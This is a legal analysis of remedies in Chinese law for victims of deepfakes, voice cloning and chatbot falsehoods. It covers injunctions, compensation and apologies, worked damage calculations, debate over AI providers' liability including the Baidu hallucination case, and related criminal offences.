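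It is hard to establish how often people now seek or obtain these orders, and the release accompanying the Opinions gives no figures. He Xiaorong's call for greater use of them suggests the Supreme People's Court thought judges had issued them too rarely.

### Copies that come back

An order binds the people and companies it names. If the woman gets an order against one platform and the clip appears on another, she needs a new notice or a new order. She first has to find the copy, which means searching for a video she would rather never see again. She may never learn of copies in private chat groups.

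The wording of the order affects how much of this work falls on her. An order to remove the clip at one web address is easy to obey but does not cover the next upload. An order covering the same clip wherever it appears on the platform is better, because the platform can search for copies automatically.

Ordinary hashes are poor at this task because compressing the video again changes the hash. Platforms can instead use perceptual fingerprints, which record the broad pattern of light and dark in the frames and stay nearly the same after compression. Cropping or mirroring the picture can defeat them, and a newly generated clip has a new fingerprint. To catch a new clip, the platform would have to look for the woman's face in every upload, which would mean scanning the faces of all its other users too.

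### The danger to lawful speech

Courts grant these injunctions before they have fully examined the facts, so some orders will stop true speech. Suppose a resident posts genuine footage of a factory manager telling workers to dump waste in a river. The manager applies for an injunction, claiming the video is a deepfake. If the judge hears only the manager, the application may look much like the woman's.

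Wrongly blocking a video would do more harm in the factory case than in the sexual video case. A judge who blocks a genuine sexual video as fake deprives the public of nothing of value, and publishing it without consent would be unlawful anyway. Wrongly blocking the factory video would keep information from residents while they could still act on it. Courts can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence against sexual deepfakes than against material about public affairs. In the factory case, the judge should at least contact the resident and ask for the original file, which an online hearing could make possible within a day.

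Companies can use Article 997 as well, and a business accused of selling unsafe food has every reason to ask for an early order.

Under the preservation model, the person who posted the material can ask the court once to reconsider the order, which stays in force meanwhile. They can also claim compensation if the application was wrong. These safeguards are a good reason to borrow from that model even if the injunction is a separate remedy. A short time limit on the order would also help, because the applicant would have to go back to court, rather than the person who has had to stop speaking.

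## Compensation, apology and prosecution

Under Article 995 of the Civil Code, a claimant at trial can seek an end to the fake, an apology, the restoration of their reputation and the removal of any remaining effects. No time limit applies to these requests. Claims for compensation fall under Article 1182 for financial loss and Article 1183 for serious mental distress, and the usual three-year limit applies to both.

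### Orders that do not involve money

A final order to stop can require the defendant to delete a clip or withdraw a synthetic voice. The claimant should ask for the voice model to be deleted too, because a company that deletes cloned audiobooks can still use the model to generate more. Article 47 of the Personal Information Protection Law supports this request, since it requires companies to delete data they handled unlawfully. But a company that trained one model on thousands of speakers could reply that the model has no separate part to delete for any one of them.

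Article 1000 of the Code requires an apology to be in proportion to what the defendant did and how far the effects spread. According to WIPO, the court in the Yin case, which concerned a voice actor's cloned voice, found that the form of apology Yin requested met this test. If a defendant refuses to apologise, the court can publish an announcement or the judgment and charge the defendant for it.

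A correction works best when it reaches the people who saw the falsehood. *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (Xu Wei, 2025), a paper on what AI service providers should pay, cites a 2017 case from Liaoyuan in north-east China. The court ordered someone who had posted false claims on their WeChat feed to apologise there.

A notice on a platform's front page can make things worse for the victim of a sexual deepfake, because many more people would learn that the clip exists. She may prefer a signed letter she can show her employer. Civil courts decide only what the parties ask for, so she can leave a public notice out of her claim.

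### Financial loss

Article 1182 bases compensation for financial loss on either the victim's loss or the infringer's gain. If neither figure is clear and the parties cannot agree on a sum, the court sets one. The Tort Liability Law of 2009 let victims rely on the infringer's gain only when their own loss was hard to establish. Xu reads the change in wording to mean that claimants can now choose either measure.

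For someone who sells the use of their face or voice, the main loss is usually the licence fee they should have received. They may also lose later work if the fake makes their image less attractive to advertisers.

The infringer's gain is harder to calculate because it includes only the profit that came from using the claimant's face or voice. In one of the Supreme People's Court's typical cases, described by China Justice Observer, a court held that a software company infringed Peng's portrait right by using Peng's portrait to develop a face-swapping app. Such a company could argue that customers would have paid just as much for the software with another face in it. The claimant could answer that the company at least saved the fee it should have paid to use the portrait.

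When a court sets the amount of compensation itself, it can award at most 500,000 yuan for infringements committed online. This cap comes from the Supreme People's Court's 2014 interpretation on personal rights online, and the Supreme People's Court kept it when revising the interpretation in 2020 to fit the Code. Xu writes that awards for personality rights, unlike those for intellectual property, have no upper or lower limit, which is true under Article 1182 alone but not for online cases under the interpretation.

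The ceiling limits only the court's estimate. An actress who can prove that she lost a contract worth two million yuan because of a fake advertisement can claim the two million, and any damages for distress are separate.

The same interpretation counts the reasonable cost of investigating and collecting evidence as part of the financial loss. Courts can choose whether to add lawyers' fees that comply with official rules on charges, so a claimant who wins may still have to pay part of their own legal bill.

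Court fees are low. Courts charge between 100 and 500 yuan for a personality-rights case, plus 1% of the part of any compensation claim between 50,000 and 100,000 yuan and 0.5% of the part above that. The loser normally pays, and the court divides the fee if each side wins in part.

### Mental distress

Under Article 1183, only individuals can claim damages for distress, and the distress must be serious. A company whose reputation suffers can seek only a correction and compensation for its financial loss.

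Scholars disagree about how strict the word "serious" should be, though they broadly agree that minor upset earns nothing. The Supreme People's Court's interpretation on distress damages lists what judges should consider in setting the sum:

- how blameworthy the defendant was;
- the purpose, method and setting of the infringement;
- its consequences;
- the defendant's profit;
- the defendant's ability to pay;
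- the average standard of living where the court sits.

The last two factors do not depend on how much the victim suffered, so the same clip could lead to a smaller award against a student in a poor county than against a company in Shanghai.

### What courts have ordered

Most of the following orders come from the Beijing Internet Court's 2025 typical cases, translated in China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*. In the micro-drama case, an actress successfully sued over an AI character with her face.

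| Case | Who was sued | What the court ordered | What the money was for and how the court set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin (cloned voice) | Five companies in the supply chain | Written apologies from two companies; 250,000 yuan from two | Financial loss, based on the circumstances of the infringement, the price of similar products and the number of plays |
| Micro-drama (actress's face) | Production company and platform company | Published written apology; compensation | Financial loss |
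| Li (cloned voice and lecture footage) | Media company selling books | Apology; compensation | Financial loss and the reasonable cost of enforcing Li's rights |
| Liao (face-swap templates) | Company behind the app | Written apology; compensation | Distress |
| Cheng (sexualised anime pictures) | The man who made them | Public apology; compensation | Distress |
| He (AI companion) | Company behind the app | Public apology; compensation | Distress and financial loss |

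The court's summaries of the last four cases leave out the sums awarded, as does the People's Daily account of the micro-drama judgment, so it is hard for a new claimant to predict an award. The types of compensation are more informative. Yin, the actress and Li, whose faces or voices had a market value, were compensated for financial loss. Cheng, who was humiliated, was compensated for distress.

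Liao is the exception. The company charged for its templates but had to pay only for distress, probably because Liao's portrait claim failed. If the templates did not use Liao's portrait, Liao had no portrait fee to lose.

Where the sums are known, claimants received much less than they asked for. Yin claimed 600,000 yuan and got 42%. Wang, the voice actor in Shanghai, got a sixth of her claim, and Zhou, the former employee in Hangzhou, got a fifth. These ratios are low partly because asking for more adds little to the court fee. Once a claim is above 100,000 yuan, each additional 100,000 adds only 500 yuan, so claimants have little reason to ask for less.

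### A voice actor with a known fee

Suppose a voice actor licenses a synthetic version of her voice to a navigation app for 80,000 yuan a year. An audiobook company clones her voice without asking and uses the clone for nine months. She spends 2,000 yuan on a notary and 8,000 on a lawyer.

Her loss is nine months of the annual fee:

80,000 × 9/12 = 60,000 yuan

The company made a profit of 500,000 yuan in those months, and her voice accounted for 8% of the time that customers spent listening. Its gain from her voice was therefore roughly:

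500,000 × 0.08 = 40,000 yuan

She should choose the first measure. If the court accepts all her costs, she receives 60,000 + 10,000 = 70,000 yuan. If she never sells a licence for less than a year, she can argue for the full 80,000 yuan, which would bring the total to 90,000 yuan.

The company will say that her usual fee for a navigation licence doesn't apply, because reading out street names is different from narrating novels. She can reply that a novel needs far more speech. Her fee for reading one audiobook in a studio would be a worse comparison, because the company could use the clone for any number of books. If the court rejects every comparison, it sets its own figure below the ceiling, and the navigation licence is still useful evidence.

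She would find it harder to get damages for distress. She already sells a synthetic version of her voice, so the harm looks mainly commercial, unless the clone was used to read out something degrading.

### A private person with no market value

Suppose a nurse's former boyfriend puts her face into a pornographic clip and sends it to forty of her colleagues. Nobody has ever paid to use her picture, and he made no money from the clip. A court could invent a licence fee, but that would make little sense because she would never have sold her consent.

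She can prove that she spent 1,200 yuan on a notary and 2,400 on counselling and lost 900 in wages, a total of 4,500 yuan. The judge allows 4,000 of her lawyer's 6,000 yuan fee, which brings her financial loss to 8,500 yuan.

The rest depends on the judge's view of her distress. The man acted deliberately, the content was sexual and he chose an audience she sees every day, all of which support a higher sum. His modest salary supports a lower one. If the judge settles on 15,000 yuan, she receives 23,500 in total. After paying her expenses and the lawyer's full bill, she is left with 13,000.

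No formula sets the 15,000, and another judge might reasonably award half or twice as much. She can strengthen her case with medical records, messages from colleagues and evidence that she changed jobs or stopped working. The apology and the deletion of the clip may well matter more to her than the money.

### How much AI service providers should pay

Unlike the former boyfriend, who meant to hurt the nurse, a company whose chatbot invents a criminal record for someone usually doesn't know that the person exists. Xu, a law professor in Shanghai, argues that such a company should pay a modest sum, usually with nothing for distress. Xu wrote the paper before the Opinions came out, and the Shanghai Law Society republished it on 16 October 2026, about five weeks after their release.

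Xu reasons that a chatbot shows each answer to one user at a time, so fewer people see a falsehood than would see it in a public post. The provider knows that its model will sometimes produce false statements but cannot know which ones, so it is careless rather than acting with intent. The provider also works in an industry that the state wants to encourage. In the Ultraman copyright case, which Xu mentions, the Guangzhou Internet Court awarded 10,000 yuan including costs. Xu suggests that even this sum may have been partly punitive if the system had produced few of the pictures.

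Xu concludes from the same facts that the distress will seldom be serious enough for compensation under Article 1183, except when a provider receives a proper notice and does nothing. Xu would also exclude harm caused by users who pass on a false answer, since Article 1175 makes third parties responsible for the damage they cause.

Other parts of Xu's argument favour victims. Xu would treat a false answer as initial proof that the person's reputation suffered, unless the provider shows otherwise. A provider that ignored a first notice would pay for any later notices. If a model is likely to repeat the falsehood, the court could award compensation in advance.

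Xu also wants the legislature to set a fixed range of damages, so that victims who cannot prove a loss could still win compensation. Taiwan's data protection law sets a range of 500 to 20,000 New Taiwan dollars per person for each incident. When the mainland legislature was drafting the Personal Information Protection Law, some people proposed 500 to 1,000 yuan per victim, but the drafters feared that a large data leak would lead to ruinous damages. Xu thinks this fear is misplaced for chatbots, because a false answer usually concerns one person and few victims will sue.

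The provider would send a correction to the users who saw the falsehood instead of an apology, which Xu considers more suitable for deliberate wrongs. If a chatbot told 40 users that a dentist had lost their licence, for example, the provider could search its logs and tell those users that this was false. If it could not identify them, or privacy rules stopped it from searching their conversations, it would publish the correction on a dedicated page.

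The targeted message is the paper's best idea because it reaches people who might have believed the accusation, while a newspaper notice mostly reaches people who never heard it. The message would not help a woman whose picture a user turned into pornography, because that user already knows the picture is fake.

### The case against low awards

A Nanjing lawyer's claim against Baidu, which runs one of China's main search engines, tested several of Xu's points. In September 2024 the lawyer, Li Xiaoliang, searched for his own name and found an AI-generated answer, next to a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe, saying that he had been sentenced to three years in prison. Workers' Daily's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026) adds that the answer falsely gave his crime as causing an explosion.

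Li complained repeatedly, but the accusation never fully disappeared. According to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), he sued for its deletion, an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost working time, and damages for distress. Baidu argued that nobody could foresee an AI hallucination. Courts at both levels found Baidu liable and ordered a written apology, but they awarded no money because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken steps to correct the problem.

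The result is even more favorable to the provider on compensation than Xu's proposal, but it goes against Xu on apologies. The facts also undermine the claim that few people see a chatbot's falsehoods, because anyone who looked up Li could have seen the answer, including potential clients. A falsehood seen by only one reader can still cause a serious loss if that reader is an employer or a bank.

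The court's reason for refusing money is weak. How new a technology is may help show whether a company was careless, but once a court has found fault, it is not obvious why the victim should bear the loss. The Supreme People's Court's judicial committee later took a firmer tone. According to People's Court Daily, it said that companies cannot take the profits without the liability, and that judges should curb developers' drive for profit. But the committee was discussing when companies are liable, not how much they should pay.

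Yang Xianbin (2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, proposes that providers that knew or should have known of an infringement share full liability with the user and possibly pay punitive damages. Punitive damages would need new legislation, because Article 179 of the Civil Code allows them only where a statute provides for them.

Low awards also give companies little reason to improve. Suppose a model's false answers cost 1,000 people 5,000 yuan each, a total loss of 5 million yuan. If 20 of them sue and recover everything, the company pays 100,000 yuan, so it would lose money by spending a million on a fix. Xu accepts that private claims cannot deter small harms spread over many people, and relies on regulators to punish providers instead. But fines go to the state, so the victims still bear most of the loss.

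Article 7 of the Opinions also weakens Xu's argument. Under its notice rule, a provider that acts promptly will usually owe nothing, so most providers that have to pay will have ignored a proper notice. By then the provider knows whom its system is harming, and Xu accepts that its fault may then be intentional and that distress damages become possible. The case for modest sums is therefore stronger for providers that Article 7 already protects than for those that courts will order to pay.

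### Buyers deceived by a fake endorsement

A seller who uses a celebrity's cloned voice to promote goods may owe money to the buyers as well as to the celebrity. CCTV reported that under the Opinions, buyers can claim punitive damages if the imitation amounts to fraud. It does so only if the seller deliberately misled the buyers and they bought the goods as a result.

The cloned voice of Li, the parenting expert, was used to advertise a media company's books. If a mother paid 60 yuan for one because she believed Li had recommended it, and a court found fraud, she could claim a refund plus three times the price. Three times the price is only 180 yuan, so she would get the statutory minimum of 500 yuan instead. For a 400-yuan course, she would get 1,200 yuan on top of the refund.

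Li receives none of this money, because the Consumer Protection Law calculates it from the price the buyer paid, and Li bought nothing. The law gives consumers the extra sum to punish dishonest sellers and to make small claims worth bringing. Article 1182 compensates Li's separate loss, based on the licence fee or the seller's profit.

Either claim can succeed without the other. If the advertisement had clearly said that AI produced the voice and that Li had no connection with the books, the buyers would have trouble proving fraud, but the company would still have used Li's voice without consent. If Li had licensed the voice and the seller had used it to lie about what the course contained, the buyers could still claim fraud.

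Customers' claims can also affect a celebrity's claim. A seller that has refunded a thousand customers and paid each of them 500 yuan may have no profit left, so a celebrity who sues later would do better to claim a licence fee than the seller's profits.

### When a fake is a crime

Article 20 of the Opinions covers crimes committed with AI. People's Court Daily gives the example of a driver who switches on driver assistance, uses an unauthorised device to defeat the system's monitoring and causes an accident. Zhou Jiahai of the Supreme People's Court told the same newspaper that courts should punish deliberate AI crimes severely but treat innovation in developing and using AI with caution.

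The offences most relevant to the target of a fake are older than the technology:

| Offence | Typical threshold | Prison sentence | Who normally prosecutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult or defamation (Criminal Law, Article 246) | Serious circumstances; for online defamation, 5,000 views or 500 reposts are enough | Up to 3 years | The victim |
| Fraud (Article 266) | 3,000 yuan for fraud by telephone or online | Up to 3 years; up to life for the largest sums | The state |
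| Producing or distributing obscene material for profit (Article 363) | 20 videos or 10,000 views | Up to 3 years; up to life in the gravest cases | The state |
| Distributing obscene material without seeking profit (Article 364) | 40 videos or 20,000 views | Up to 2 years | The state |

Defamation requires an invented fact, whereas insult covers public humiliation even if nobody believes the material. A face-swapped sexual clip presented as real could be both.

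For either offence, the victim must normally prosecute privately, which means she takes the case to court herself, names the accused and supplies the evidence. The judge can reject the case if she has too little evidence. She can also settle with the accused or withdraw. Since 2015, the court has been able to ask the police for help if the offence took place online and she cannot get the evidence alone. If the conduct is not serious enough for a criminal case, the police can impose a short detention or a fine.

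The state prosecutes insult and defamation when they seriously harm social order or national interests. In September 2023, the Supreme People's Court, the national prosecuting authority and the police ministry issued guidance with examples of such cases. These include attacks that drive a victim to suicide and have a grave effect on society, and attacks on a randomly chosen member of the public that spread widely and attract a large amount of vulgar abuse. The guidance also calls for heavier punishment when the offender used generative AI.

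A well-known case from Hangzhou shows how a private prosecution can become a public one. In July 2020 a man filmed a woman surnamed Gu collecting a parcel, and he and a friend invented chat messages suggesting she was having an affair with a courier. The story spread online and she lost her job. She began a private prosecution that October, and in December the authorities took over the case because of its effect on public order. In April 2021 both men received suspended one-year sentences. They had used no AI, but anyone could now add a cloned voice or a synthetic video to such a story.

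The nurse whose former boyfriend sent a clip to forty colleagues is in a weaker position. One video and forty viewers are far below the usual thresholds for distributing obscene material, so the state may have no obscenity case unless the consequences were serious. She would probably have to bring a private prosecution against him for insult. A stranger who sells 20 fake clips of celebrities is much more likely to face public prosecution, even if none of the celebrities suffered as much as she did.

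Liu Yanhong and Jiang Wenzhi (2024), in *AI 换脸行为刑法规制的纠偏*, criticise this emphasis. They argue that courts and scholars favour offences that protect society, such as those on obscene material, and overlook the serious harm to the person shown. They don't want a new offence. They want courts to recognise both offences when a single act harms both society and an individual, and to punish each act when the offender committed several. This would give more weight to the victim in a case that reaches court, but the nurse would still have to start one.

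In fraud cases, the person whose voice the criminals copied is usually not the victim of the crime. If they clone a student's voice and persuade his mother to transfer 20,000 yuan, the state prosecutes them for defrauding her. The student can bring a civil claim over his voice, but he has lost no money. Trading in the personal data used to make deepfakes can be a separate crime. China Justice Observer describes a case in which two people went to prison for illegally buying and selling more than 130 sets of personal data that included facial information.

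A criminal case can reduce the victim's compensation. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2021 interpretation on criminal procedure, courts generally do not accept claims for mental distress caused by a crime, either within the criminal case or in a separate civil lawsuit. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and under Article 187 of the Civil Code, criminal punishment does not remove civil liability. But distress damages made up nearly two-thirds of the nurse's award, so she should get legal advice on this rule before starting a prosecution.
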